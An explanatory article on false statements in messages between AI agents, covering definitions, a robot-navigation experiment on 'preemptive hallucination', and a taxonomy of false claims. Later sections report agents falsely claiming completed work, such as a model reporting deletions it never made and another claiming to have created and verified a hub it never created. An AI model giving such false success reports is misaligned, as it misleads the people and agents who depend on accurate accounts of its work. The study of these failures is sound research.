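# Hallucination in messages between AI agents: its types, its measurement and its effect on tasks

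## What counts as a hallucination when one AI agent writes to another?

AI agents that share a task coordinate mostly by writing to one another in ordinary language, and some of what they write is false. Researchers usually call a false or unfounded statement by a language model a hallucination. The term needs extra care when agents write to each other, because the reader is another program that may act on the message at once. Suppose a robot is searching a flat for a mug while a helper agent with a ceiling camera guides it by text. The robot writes that it sees a long hallway. The helper replies, "Good. Now that you have turned left, go straight on to the kitchen." But the robot has not moved since the conversation began, and going straight on would take it down the hallway, away from the kitchen.

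### Agents and what they can see

An agent is a language model that takes actions in a loop as well as writing text. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe this loop in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*. The model plans a step, such as moving a robot or editing a file, based on its current understanding of the situation. It carries out the step, typically by calling an external tool, then uses the result to update its memory and its understanding. In a group, each pass through the loop also includes sending messages to other agents.

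Those messages don't have to be text. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, and one model can send these lists directly to another, which researchers call latent communication. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen works on latent communication and describes the disadvantages of text. The sender has to produce a message one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the receiver has to process it all again. A token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. Raw capacity overstates the useful information, and a message can contain many tokens, but text still tends to lose some information, including the sender's uncertainty. The helper's sentence about the left turn would look the same whether the model had given the turn a probability of 99% or 55%.

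Most designers use text anyway, because people can read it, different kinds of models can exchange it, and the message history serves as an audit log. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), another survey, also finds that explicit messages are dominant and attributes this to their transparency and controllability. Text also makes false messages easier to study, because a sentence is much easier to compare with what happened than a list of numbers is.

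Messages matter so much because each agent sees only part of the world and of its partner's work, a condition called partial observability. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of test tasks built around this condition. Each agent gets a local view and any messages the others send it. In one task, two agents hold different parts of the evidence needed to answer a question. In another, five agents look for a 20-minute meeting slot, and each can read only its own calendar. A third puts agents on a grid where they see only the squares around them, and a message sent in one round arrives at the start of the next. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) gives agents different views of a maze.

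In the calendar task, an agent that reads "I am free at 2:10" has nothing to check the claim against. It can ask again, but the answer will come from the same source.

*MACRO-LLM* (2026) points out that the limits apply to time as well as space. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so it loses access to older events. An agent may therefore lose track of its own past actions, which makes its claim to have done something itself weaker evidence than it seems.

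### Claims, promises and instructions

Compare "I have moved", "I will move" and "move". Only the first is true or false at the moment the agent sends it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains the difference between a claim and an instruction with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife gave him while a detective follows and writes down everything he buys. The two lists end up identical. But if the shopping had differed from the wife's list, the mistake would have been the man's, and if it had differed from the detective's list, the mistake would have been the detective's. A claim is like the detective's list and an instruction is like the shopping list, so "move" is no less correct if the robot ignores it.

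A promise commits the sender to doing something later. According to the same encyclopedia entry, one can promise only what lies in the future and under one's own control. A robot that writes "I will move" and then stays put has broken its promise. This may leave its partner as badly off as a lie would, but the message misreported no past or present event, and the fault lies in what the robot did afterwards.

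The wording of a message does not always show whether an agent is reporting an action or announcing a plan. Agents often write in clipped phrases such as "Moving to the kitchen", which could mean that the agent has set off or that it is about to. Anyone counting false claims needs a rule for such cases. Dorbala, Sharma and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "preemptive hallucination" in a robot-search experiment, *Improving Zero-Shot ObjectNav with Generative Communication*. They told their labelling model to flag phrases like "I have moved towards the room" but not statements about future motion.

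Instructions can also contain false claims. The helper's message tells the recipient to go straight on, but its opening clause contains a false presupposition. Linguists use this term for information that a speaker takes for granted instead of stating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) includes time clauses beginning with "before", "after" or "since" among the constructions that carry presuppositions, and "now that" works the same way. The usual test is to turn the sentence into a question or a negative and see whether it still takes the information for granted. "Now that you have turned left, can you see the kitchen?" still presupposes the turn. A checker that sorted whole messages into claims, promises and instructions would classify the helper's message as an instruction and miss the error, so it needs to check each proposition a message conveys.

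### A definition with two clocks

A statement in one agent's message to another is a message hallucination if the event record contradicts it or nothing available to the sender supports it, whatever the sender's intent. The event record is the log of what the agents did and observed. A robot's record would contain the moves it executed and its camera images, and a coding agent's would contain the commands it ran and the state of the files afterwards.

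Applying the definition takes four items: the sender *s*, the time of sending *t*, the proposition *p*, and the time *u* that *p* is about, which must be no later than *t*. Write *R* for the whole event record and *R*(*s*, *t*) for everything that had reached the sender by time *t*, including its own actions and observations, its instructions and the messages it had received. Then *p* is a message hallucination if at least one of these holds:

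- *R* shows that *p* was false at *u* (a contradicted statement);
- *R*(*s*, *t*) contains nothing that supports *p* (an unsupported statement).

Whether a message is a hallucination can depend on both times in the definition. On one account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, what a speaker asserts is true or false relative to a time, usually the time of the judgment. If the helper writes at 10:02 that the robot turned left, its clause means that the robot did so at some point before 10:02. If the robot doesn't turn until 10:03, the clause was false when the helper sent it. "The hallway was empty at 10:00" stays true if someone walks in at 10:01, but "the hallway is empty", sent at 10:02, may then be false. Promises fall outside the definition because their *u* is later than their *t*.

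A lucky guess shows why the definition needs both conditions. The robot has not looked into the kitchen or been told anything about the mug, but it writes "The mug is in the kitchen", and the mug happens to be there. The sentence matches the event record, but nothing that had reached the robot supported it. It still counts as a message hallucination because a partner that learns to rely on such sentences will sooner or later go to the wrong room. A statement can also be supported but false, as when the robot sees the mug in the kitchen at 9:50, somebody moves it at 9:55, and the robot, unaware of this, reports at 10:02 that it is still there.

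Dorbala and colleagues report a real case of the unsupported kind, in which a robot whose only camera faced forward told its partner about desks and chairs behind it. The desks may well have been there, since the room was a laboratory full of them, but the robot could not see them.

The definition sets no threshold for how much support a claim needs, and two careful people labelling the same log would probably disagree most about this. For example, a language model has learned from its training that mugs are often in kitchens. This background knowledge supports "the mug is probably in the kitchen" but arguably not "the mug is in the kitchen", so a labeller should keep the hedge as part of *p*. Contradiction is easier to show than lack of support, because it takes only one log entry, while showing that a sender had no support means checking everything the sender had seen.

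### Older meanings, and the world-model definition

Earlier research also distinguished contradicted from unsupported claims. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify from it. As language models began answering questions without a source document, people also began using the word for factual errors. Lin and colleagues describe the same split in terms of faithfulness (to what the user supplied) and factuality (to the world).

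The same sentence can be a hallucination under one of these meanings but not under another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where he lives and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on factual question answering might call it correct.

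Their proposal, first posted in December 2025, is to make every evaluation declare what it measures truth against. It has these parts:

- a reference world *W*, made up of possible states, possible histories and the rules linking them;
- a view *V*, the portion of that world selected as relevant to the input, which also sets what the model can observe;
- a conflict policy *P*, which settles which source wins when sources disagree;
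- a truth function, which labels each separate claim in the output true, false or unknown.

An output is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world. The answer about Holmes is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but not if it is the real world. The proposal also covers agents. For example, an agent might be told to click "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent says it will click the Submit button, it is hallucinating, because the page has no such button.

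Liu and colleagues' scheme fits messages between agents well. The reference world is the event record, the view is the information that had reached the sender, and the policy is that the record overrides anything the agents wrote. The two definitions agree on contradicted statements but differ on lucky guesses, which Liu and colleagues would label true and so not count as hallucinations. They label a claim that nobody can evaluate "unknown" and warn against automatically counting it as a hallucination.

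Message hallucination is deliberately defined to include claims the sender had no grounds for, not only claims that contradict the state of the world. The reader of an agent's message often cannot check it, and so relies on the sender having had grounds for it. A study that logged the state of the world but not what each agent had seen can count only the contradictions, so its total is a lower bound.

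*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same group's definition in a benchmark of grid worlds, chess positions and command-line tasks, where software tracks the true state and can mark every answer. In the grid worlds, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrongly answered 0.4% of questions about things directly in view, 5.9% of questions that required tracking earlier observations, and 25.3% of questions about causes and the outcomes of actions. Whether a partner has already turned left is a question about earlier steps, so it belongs with the harder questions. The benchmark tested one model at a time, however, and error rates may be higher or lower when a model is exchanging messages with a partner.

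Other definitions in the agent literature are broader, which matters when comparing figures. Lin and colleagues' category of "communication hallucinations" includes misleading as well as false information, and its listed causes include redundant content and badly timed messages. They put a false claim to have completed a step under a separate heading, "execution hallucinations", so a false "I have moved" sent to a partner fits both. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) counts any departure in an agent's reasoning or actions from what the evidence so far, the task and the agent's role warrant. This covers claims the data contradict, references to earlier results that never existed, skipped steps, faulty inferences, and correct statements made by an agent whose role does not warrant them. Human reviewers found at least one such fault in 153 of 224 runs (68.3%) of an industrial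 maintenance system. Because the definition covers more than false messages, this figure is not the share of runs that contained one.

### Why the definition ignores intent

Philosophers treat insincerity and falsehood as separate faults. A speaker who asserts something without believing it is insincere even if it turns out to be true, and an honest speaker can be wrong. To call the helper's sentence a lie, we would have to know what the helper believed when it wrote the sentence, but an event record contains only actions and observations. It also isn't obvious that a language model has a settled belief about what it writes.

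Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's picture of the world. They separate these from incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but sounds confident because training or prompting has taught it to. Their formal test, however, checks only whether a claim in the output is false, so it flags both bluffs and honest mistakes. Somebody labelling agent logs can't separate the two either when they produce the same sentence, and the robot in the hallway goes the wrong way in either case. The difference matters more to whoever has to repair the helper, since a better camera might correct a mistaken picture of the room but would do little about a habit of bluffing.

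## What did the study that named preemptive hallucination find?

Dorbala and colleagues at the University of Maryland coined the term "preemptive hallucination" in an experiment in which a helper advised a robot searching for a target. The helper had an overhead view that included the target, while the robot's own view was often blocked. The researchers hoped that the helper's view would make the search easier, but a robot that always followed the advice found its target less often than a robot searching alone. They attributed much of this to false claims of movement in the conversations.

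Both agents in the 2024 experiment ran on GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The reasoning that links those rates to the robot's failures is still worth examining, because anyone could repeat it with a newer model.

### The robot, the helper and the conversation

A robot had to find a named object, such as a pepper shaker, in a home it had never seen and without any training for the search. Dorbala and colleagues used 100 computer-generated rooms in RoboTHOR, a simulator of indoor scenes. In each room they placed a wheeled robot with a camera and mounted a second camera 7.25 metres up. The target was a random object that occurred only once in the scene. One copy of GPT-4-turbo wrote the robot's messages from the robot's camera image, and another wrote the helper's messages from the overhead image.

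Each run lasted ten steps. At each step the robot could move 25 centimetres forward or back, turn 90 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It could therefore travel at most 2.5 metres, so it could succeed only when the target started fairly close.

The two agents talked before every step. In each exchange, the helper asked about the robot's surroundings and the robot answered. The researchers tried conversations of one, three and five exchanges. After each conversation, a language model read it and proposed one of the five moves.

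Two schemes then determined what happened to the proposal:

- In the always-obey scheme ("cooperative action"), the robot carried out the proposed move.
- In the may-decline scheme ("selective action"), the model behind the robot received the proposed move and the robot's current camera image, and answered yes or no. After a no, it chose its own move from the image, just as a robot without a helper would.

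The study excluded some runs because GPT-4-turbo returned errors for certain images that showed little except a wall. A safety measure may have mistaken these images for CAPTCHA puzzles.

### Two measures of success

The main measure was the oracle success rate. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines it as the share of runs in which the robot comes within a set distance of the target at any step. A robot that comes close enough to the target and then moves away still gets credit, as if it had stopped at the right moment.

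Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) had advised against this kind of credit in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, because a robot can stumble upon a target without recognising it. They wanted the robot to declare that it had finished and evaluators to score its position at that moment. The five moves in the Maryland experiment did not include declaring arrival, so the success rates show how often the robot got close to the object. Some of those approaches may have been luck, since a robot that moved at random succeeded in 15% of runs.

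The other measure also takes the length of the route into account. Anderson and colleagues defined it as success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/*N*) Σ *Sᵢ* × *ℓᵢ* / max(*pᵢ*, *ℓᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of runs, *Sᵢ* is 1 if run *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, *ℓᵢ* is the shortest possible distance to the target, and *pᵢ* is the distance the robot covered. SPL is 0.5 if half the runs succeed by the shortest route and the rest fail, or if every run succeeds but the robot always travels twice the shortest distance.

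In this experiment, SPL was less than three percentage points below oracle success for every model-controlled robot. Robots that reached the target mostly went there directly, as expected with so few steps, and SPL therefore adds little to the comparison between schemes.

### How the researchers counted preemptive claims

A preemptive claim is a statement that an action has been performed, made before it has been. To count such claims, Dorbala and colleagues gave each conversation to GPT-4 and averaged its answers:

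*H* = (1/*N*) Σ *Lᵢ* / *k*

The paper doesn't define every symbol, but *N* appears to be the number of runs, *k* the number of steps in a run, and *Lᵢ* the number of conversations in run *i* that GPT-4 flagged. With 100 runs of ten steps, each figure would summarise 1,000 conversations. The published percentages are consistent with this, since all but one (discussed below) are whole multiples of 0.1.

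The researchers used GPT-4 as the classifier. They told it that the two agents were supposed to discuss only their surroundings, and that it should not assume any action had taken place during the conversation. They then asked whether the conversation contained any "preemptive motions", meaning claims of past movement but not plans to move, and instructed the model to "Answer only with Yes or No."

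The robot could not move while it was talking, which made this kind of labelling easier than usual. Any claim that it had moved since the conversation began was false, and the classifier could label it as false without a log of the robot's moves. But a remark such as "I have moved closer to the table" might be true of a move at an earlier step, and a classifier given only the current conversation can't check that.

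The label also doesn't record who made the claim. The paper's abstract describes preemptive hallucination as the helper's mistake, but in one of the paper's examples a robot claims to have entered a room, and a "yes" label covers both cases. The measure also doesn't record whether the robot entered the room afterwards.

Nobody appears to have checked the classifier against human labels for these conversations. Dorbala and colleagues justified using GPT-4 by citing the accuracy that Guo, Huang and colleagues reported for it in *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024). Guo and colleagues studied simulated household helpers and used GPT-4 to label three kinds of cooperative behaviour in the helpers' messages: sharing information, giving leadership or assistance, and asking for guidance. Recognising a request for guidance is a different task from noticing that "now that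 you're in the hallway" presupposes a move that never took place. GPT-4 may have been good at both, but its accuracy in labelling cooperative behaviour is weak evidence that it could detect false presuppositions. With a hand-labelled sample, the researchers could have estimated its errors and corrected the totals.

### The results

The table combines the results of Dorbala and colleagues for navigation and for preemptive claims.

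| Exchanges before each move | What the robot did | Conversations with a preemptive claim | Proposals accepted | Oracle success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moved at random | – | – | 15% | 11.69% |
| None | Searched alone | – | – | 22% | 21.50% |
| 1 | Always obeyed | 48.2% | 100% | 19% | 18.38% |
| 1 | Could decline | 50.5% | 23.2% | 26% | 24.13% |
| 3 | Always obeyed | 77.9% | 100% | 19% | 17.94% |
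| 3 | Could decline | 78.0% | 22.8% | 24% | 22.19% |
| 5 | Always obeyed | 81.6% | 100% | 9% | 8.50% |
| 5 | Could decline | 80.7% | 18.9% | 32% | 29.15% |

With five exchanges, the obedient robot did worse than the one moving at random, and the robot that could decline advice did best. The researchers concluded that a robot should keep its own judgement when it takes advice.

Some of these gaps are small for 100 runs. If we treat the runs as independent, a drop from 22% to 9% would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so obeying after five exchanges probably made things worse. The rise from 22% to 32% is less certain, because a gap that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. The differences between 19%, 22%, 24% and 26% could easily be noise.

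The 50.5% in the table appears in an earlier version of the paper and in Sharma (2024), *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction*, a dissertation by one of the experiment's two lead researchers. Both also give 34.55%. The latest version of the paper, from October 2024, instead gives 34.55% for preemptive claims by the one-exchange robot that could decline, and 42.51% for "ghost objects", a separate measure of mentions of objects that aren't there. The group's project page, *Improving Zero-Shot ObjectNav via Generative Communication* (2024), gives the same two figures as the latest version.

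The earlier pair is almost certainly right. A rate of 34.55% would mean 345.5 flagged conversations out of 1,000, which is not a whole number, whereas 50.5% means 505. A 14-point difference between the two schemes at one exchange would also be odd, since the conversations came from the same prompts and the rates are nearly the same at three and five exchanges. The latest version merges two earlier tables, and the ghost-object figure was probably put in the wrong column during the merge.

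### Do agents make more false claims as they talk longer?

The share of conversations with a preemptive claim rises from about half to about four fifths as conversations get longer. This share would rise with length even if the agents' error rate stayed the same, because each conversation gets a single yes/no label and a longer one has more places for a false claim to appear. Dorbala and colleagues interpret the rise as the model getting progressively worse.

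Suppose every exchange has the same chance *q* of containing a preemptive claim, regardless of what came before. A conversation of *n* exchanges then contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. If *q* is 48.2%, the rate for a single exchange in the always-obey scheme, 86% of three-exchange conversations and 96% of five-exchange ones should contain a preemptive claim. The actual figures were lower, at 77.9% and 81.6%. Solving for *q* gives about 48% for one exchange, 40% for three and 29% for five. The may-decline scheme gives almost the same values.

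The published increase is therefore not evidence that agents become more error-prone as they talk. If anything, it suggests they become less so. The 29% shouldn't be taken too literally, though, because exchanges in one conversation are not independent. An agent that has written that it is in the kitchen will probably go on writing as if it were. Dorbala and colleagues suggest that such cascades may explain the increase, but their label can't show a cascade because it treats a conversation with one false claim the same as a conversation with nine. The number of false claims per exchange may have risen while the share of affected conversations levelled off.

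Conversations of different lengths also differed in content. The researchers told the helper how many questions it had to ask before giving any instruction. When it had to ask only one question, it tended to go straight to commands, and words such as "forward" and "move" were more prominent. In longer conversations it asked about rooms, doors and what the robot could see, so a one-exchange conversation can't be treated as the start of a five-exchange one. Longer texts also make a false alarm from the classifier more likely. Labelling each message separately would have avoided most of these problems.

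### Did the false claims make the robot fail?

The paper reports a "strong correlation" between preemptive claims and navigation performance, particularly in the always-obey scheme. Each scheme's correlation is based on only three points, one for each conversation length. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is −0.58 when the robot always obeys, meaning that more preemptive claims go with less success, and +0.35 when the robot can decline, meaning the opposite. Using the faulty 34.55% changes the +0.35 only to +0.33. Neither correlation is close to statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which with three points requires a correlation stronger than 0.997 in either direction.

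The individual steps don't fit the explanation well either. In the always-obey scheme, the share of conversations with a preemptive claim rose by 30 points from one exchange to three, while success stayed at 19%. From three exchanges to five, the share rose by less than 4 points, but success fell by 10 points. If the false claims were lowering success, most of the drop should have appeared in the first interval, unless the effect depended on the number of such claims in each conversation, which nobody counted.

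The most informative comparison is at five exchanges, where about 81% of conversations contained a preemptive claim under each scheme, but the success rate was 9% under one and 32% under the other. The schemes differed in how the robot used the advice. The robot that could decline proposed moves accepted only 18.9% of them.

Dorbala and colleagues suggest that the robot declined because it would not trust proposals based on hallucinated conversations. This is hard to reconcile with the prompt they print for the yes/no choice, which includes the target, the proposed move and the robot's camera image, but not the conversation. Without the conversation, the model couldn't detect that the helper had imagined a left turn, though it could detect that moving ahead would hit a cupboard. The robot's acceptance rate also barely changed, from 23.2% to 22.8%, over the interval in which preemptive claims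 increased most.

When a robot declined and chose its own move, the researchers' prompt also gave it the shortest-path distance to the target, which a real robot in an unfamiliar home would not have. The robot that searched alone got the same clue, but the printed prompts for the conversation don't include it. Part of the gap between obeying and searching alone may therefore come from the distance clue rather than from inaccurate messages.

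The prompt for the model that turned the conversation into a move already stated that the robot had not moved, so that model had a reason to disregard a claim such as "you have entered the room". The claim may have misled it anyway, since language models don't reliably follow such reminders, but we can't assume that a false claim in the conversation led to a wrong move.

Another plausible explanation for the bad advice is that the helper often didn't know where the robot was. The researchers tested this in their laboratory by laying numbered grids of 16, 36, 64 and 144 cells over the overhead image and asking GPT-4-turbo to locate a black robot with an orange sensor on top. The model did somewhat better on the smaller grids but was never precise, and when they put the robot in four different places, it named only two different cells. Adding pictures from the robot's own camera didn't help.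 A helper that has lost track of the robot will give poor directions even if it never claims that the robot has moved. Losing track of the robot wouldn't by itself explain why success fell between three and five exchanges, but it could explain why obeying the helper was no better than searching alone in the shorter conversations.

In an additional experiment in the paper's appendix, the robot decided before each step whether to ask for help. If it asked, it obeyed, and if it didn't, it searched alone. Its success rate rose with the length of the conversations, from 20% to 23% to 26%. The decline with length therefore appears only when the robot has to talk and obey.

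The experiment produced the data for a better test of whether preemptive claims caused the failures. Each of the roughly 1,000 conversations in a condition led to a proposed move, and the simulator can calculate whether that move would have brought the robot closer to the target. One could compare proposals after flagged conversations with proposals after unflagged ones of the same length. If the flagged ones were no worse, preemptive claims would be an unlikely cause. If they were worse, one could then delete the false claims from the conversations and ask for the moves again. The published averages don't allow either comparison. They do show that obeying after five exchanges was harmful in this set-up, but they are weak evidence that preemptive claims caused the harm.

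### Changing the prompts on a real robot

Dorbala and colleagues also tried the system in their laboratory, using a small wheeled robot called a Turtlebot 2 and a GoPro camera on the ceiling. The targets included a white basket, a red ball and a steering wheel. They rewrote the prompts to reduce the errors they saw:

- They told the helper that the robot could not move while the two were speaking.
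- They asked the helper to work out the robot's position and orientation relative to the target, and told it how many questions it had left.
- They described the robot's appearance, including the orange part on top, and told the helper to give directions from the robot's perspective.
- They explained that the white rectangles on the black floor were reflections of the ceiling lights, which the helper had kept mistaking for a table.

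They report that these changes helped curb preemptive claims. But they give only example conversations as evidence, with no counts from before and after, and they made several changes at once, so it is unclear which ones helped. The changes still seem worth testing, and the first looks the most relevant to false claims of movement.

That change also casts doubt on the simulator results. In an early version of the paper, the researchers were surprised that GPT-4 assumed the robot had moved despite "being told that the agent cannot execute actions". The printed simulator prompts for the two speakers don't contain that instruction. They tell the helper to guide the robot to the target, and the robot to reach the target and answer concisely. The researchers gave the rule to the classifier but apparently not to the agents it was judging. Two models that have to discuss a journey for five exchanges,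 without knowing that the robot is standing still, might well start to describe the robot as moving. The 48–82% range may therefore partly reflect the missing instruction, and a rerun with that instruction added would show how much.

The laboratory conversations also show that an unfounded statement doesn't always lead to a bad move. The robot that described desks behind it, where it had no camera, was looking for the white basket. The helper combined the robot's description with its own view, concluded that the robot was facing the wrong way, and told it to turn round. The model then proposed a right turn, which was a correct first move.

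### Ghost objects

The researchers' second measure of hallucination covered mentions of objects that are not in the environment, which they called ghost objects. According to Sharma, they gave BERT, an older and much smaller language model, the conversation and a vocabulary of the objects in the environment, and measured the overlap. The ghost-object rate is 100% minus that overlap. Excluding the misplaced row, the rate was either 34.55% or 32.73% in every condition. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 described images consistently and that its problems were with actions.

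The rate takes only two values across six conditions, equal to 19/55 and 18/55, which is strange for an average over 1,000 conversations. This suggests that the calculation compared one pooled list of about 55 words in each condition, and that the conditions differed by a single word. The 42.51% in the latest version is not a multiple of 1/55, which is another sign that it doesn't belong there. If the rate was calculated this way, it stayed flat because the measure was too coarse to show a change, and it can't support the conclusion that claims about actions got worse while descriptions of objects did not.

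Word overlap has other weaknesses as a test of truth. It can penalize a question such as "Is there a sofa near you?", which mentions a sofa without claiming that one exists, or a correct description that uses a word outside the vocabulary, such as "couch" for "sofa". It also passes any object that exists somewhere in the environment, even if the speaker puts it in the wrong place or has never seen it, so it would not have caught the desks behind the robot. In one of the paper's laboratory examples, which used the open model LLaVA in place of GPT-4-turbo, the robot assured the helper that nothing blocked its path to the steering wheel and mentioned a table and a chair. The camera images showed no clear view of the steering wheel, and the room had much more in it. The steering wheel, the table and the chair may all have been real, in which case the conversation would score well.

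No later study appears to have reused either measure. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) independently found a partial fix for the problem of unseen objects. They had a simulated robot and a simulated humanoid do household tasks together, and separately recorded everything each agent observed. They could then sort each object mentioned in a message by who had seen it: both agents, only the sender, only the receiver, or neither.

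When sending a message used up a turn, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, mentioned objects 511 times, and in 337 of those mentions (66%) neither agent had seen the object. When messages did not use up a turn, the same was true of 245 of 375 mentions (65%). Only 59 of the 511 mentions (12%) were of something the sender had seen and the receiver had not, which is the information a partner needs most. The agents also completed fewer tasks when they could talk than when they could not.

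These percentages are not comparable with the ghost-object rate, because they include mentions of objects that exist but that nobody has seen yet, which the Maryland experiment does not count as errors. They are also not the share of messages that were false. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe the mentions of unseen objects as "hallucinated or forecasted", since an agent may name an object in a plan to go and look for it. Their main method detects only objects that an agent refers to by their exact simulator label. When messages were free, it found about 15% of the references that a language model found in a sample of the same conversations, although most of the additional references were also to unseen objects.

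## Which kinds of false claim do agents make to one another?

Dorbala and colleagues counted two kinds of error, claims of movement and mentions of absent objects. Agents can also misreport what a partner did, what the two of them agreed, or what somebody else said. A labeller can describe any of these errors by what the claim is about, when the claim was made relative to the event, and whether the event record contradicts it or merely fails to support it. For example, the helper's remark about the left turn was a claim about a partner's action, and the record contradicted it. It was also preemptive if the robot turned left afterwards.

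### What the claim is about

| Subject of the claim | Example message | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's own action | "I've pushed the fix." | The sender never ran the push command. |
| The partner's action | "Now that you've renamed the function, I'll change the calls." | The partner hasn't renamed it. |
| An object or state of the world | "The settings file is in the main folder." | It is in a subfolder. |
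| An agreement | "As we agreed, I'll leave the login page to you." | The two never discussed the login page. |
| What a third agent said | "The tester says the build is fine." | The tester reported two failures. |

Most claims in coding agents' reports are about the sender's own work. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a language model to extract about 20,600 claims from the final reports of agents working for real software developers. In 62.7% of these claims, the agent said it had done something; in 32.0%, it stated an outcome ("the bug is fixed"); and in 5.3%, it said it had *not* done something. These reports were written for people, but an agent that delegates work receives similar ones.

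A single log entry can refute a claim of inaction, such as "I did not modify the config", but confirming one requires checking the whole log. A claim about an outcome is a claim about the state of the world, even when the same sentence also reports an action. An agent that writes "I fixed the bug" claims both that it changed the code and that the bug is gone, and either can be true without the other.

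An agent can also describe an object wrongly by mixing it up with something else. *Phantom Merge* (2026) defines this error for agents that choose one item and then describe it. The description may include a detail the agent saw on a different item, or a requirement copied from the user's request. Suppose an agent asks another to find a meeting room with a projector. The second agent picks Room 4 and writes, "Room 4 has a projector." It may have seen the projector in Room 6, or it may have seen no projector and be repeating the request. The delegating agent is unlikely to notice the mistake in the latter case, because the report contains what it asked for. A checker that searches the log for "projector" will also find the word, so it has to look for evidence about Room 4 specifically.

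To check a claim that agents agreed on something, a reader has to look at their messages rather than at the files or the room. An agent may propose something, get no answer, and later write as if the others had agreed.

A relayed claim reports what another agent said and also suggests that it is true. Suppose a tester wrongly says that a build is fine. An agent that writes "The tester says the build is fine" has relayed the message accurately. If it writes only "The build is fine", it makes the claim its own, and the record contradicts it.

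*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also sorts false claims by subject. Its categories include a model's reports of its own uncertainty and capabilities, which the table above doesn't list separately. "I can open that folder" and "I'm certain" are both claims about the sender's state. An investigator can often check the first against a log, but not the second. The scheme has no separate categories for claims about a partner's actions or about agreements, which matter much more when agents work together.

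### Four histories of one sentence

Suppose that agent A has to change a port number in a settings file from 8000 to 8080. At 10:02 it writes to agent B, "The file is updated." The sentence is false in each of these histories:

- A makes the change at 10:05. The claim was preemptive.
- A doesn't make the change at any point, before or after the message. This is a never-performed claim.
- A made the change at 9:50, but a third agent restored the old file at 9:58. The claim is stale: it was true earlier and is now false.
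- A edited the file at 10:00 but typed 8008. A performed the action and misreported the result.

The table gives the outcome of four possible checks, assuming that nobody touches the file again.

| Check | Preemptive | Never performed | Stale | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did A edit the file at any time? | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Did A edit the file before 10:02? | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
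| Did the file contain 8080 at 10:02? | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Does the file contain 8080 at the end? | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |

Reading the file as it stood at 10:02 always shows that the claim was false, but not what B should do about it. B only has to wait three minutes if the claim is preemptive, but waiting is useless if A is never going to make the change. At 10:04 nobody can use the log to determine which case it is, because the entries so far are identical in both.

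A checker needs the third agent's log as well as A's to recognise the stale claim. It also needs the task instructions, which set out what the file was supposed to contain, to recognise the wrong result. Anyone who inspects only the finished files will count the preemptive claim as true.

A message can also become false before it is read. Suppose the third agent had restored the old file at 10:04 and B had opened the message at 10:06. A's sentence would have been true when A sent it, so it would not be a message hallucination, but B would be just as badly informed.

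*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by agents under pressure, includes a clear example of a never-performed claim. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its query quota without deleting anything, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. If it had deleted only some of them, the same report would have been an overclaim, which describes more work than the agent's own event record shows.

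A single report can contain several kinds of false claim. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tested agents on working copies of four office services. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a "hub" in the file-storage service Box and add a set of result files to it. Without the service's documentation, the model never called the function that creates hubs. It tried a different feature, collections, and got back a response with every field empty. It then listed the existing collections and found only "Favorites". In its final summary, the model claimed that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result.

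The agent never created the hub. It tried to add something, but in the wrong place and without success. It also ran a check, but the check gave it no reason to think that the hub existed. The summary as a whole is a false success, a claim that a task is complete when an independent check shows that it is not. A labeller who recorded only "false success" would not distinguish the step that the agent skipped from the steps that went wrong.

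Stale claims can come from the software around the model. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documented four fabrication incidents in an agent system in everyday use and traced all four to misleading material that the system had put into the model's context, such as old alerts left in the chat history. An agent that reads an undated alert has some support for writing "the server is down". A checker that looks only at what the agent saw would therefore accept the claim, so it also has to check the server.

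### Contradicted or merely unsupported

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a sample of claims with the logs by hand. They print three that they judged unsupported:

- "All tests pass." The agent had searched the text of the test files but had not run any tests.
- "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." The log contains edits and status checks but no push.
- "Created PR #117." The agent had inspected the results of an automatic build and read some files, but had not created a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes).

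The definition of message hallucination separates these cases. If the log records every command and contains no push, it contradicts the claim to have pushed. Nothing contradicts "All tests pass", because the tests might well have passed if somebody had run them. The claim about the pull request is less clear, because the sentence doesn't specify who created it, and someone else may have opened it, or it may have been opened in an earlier session.

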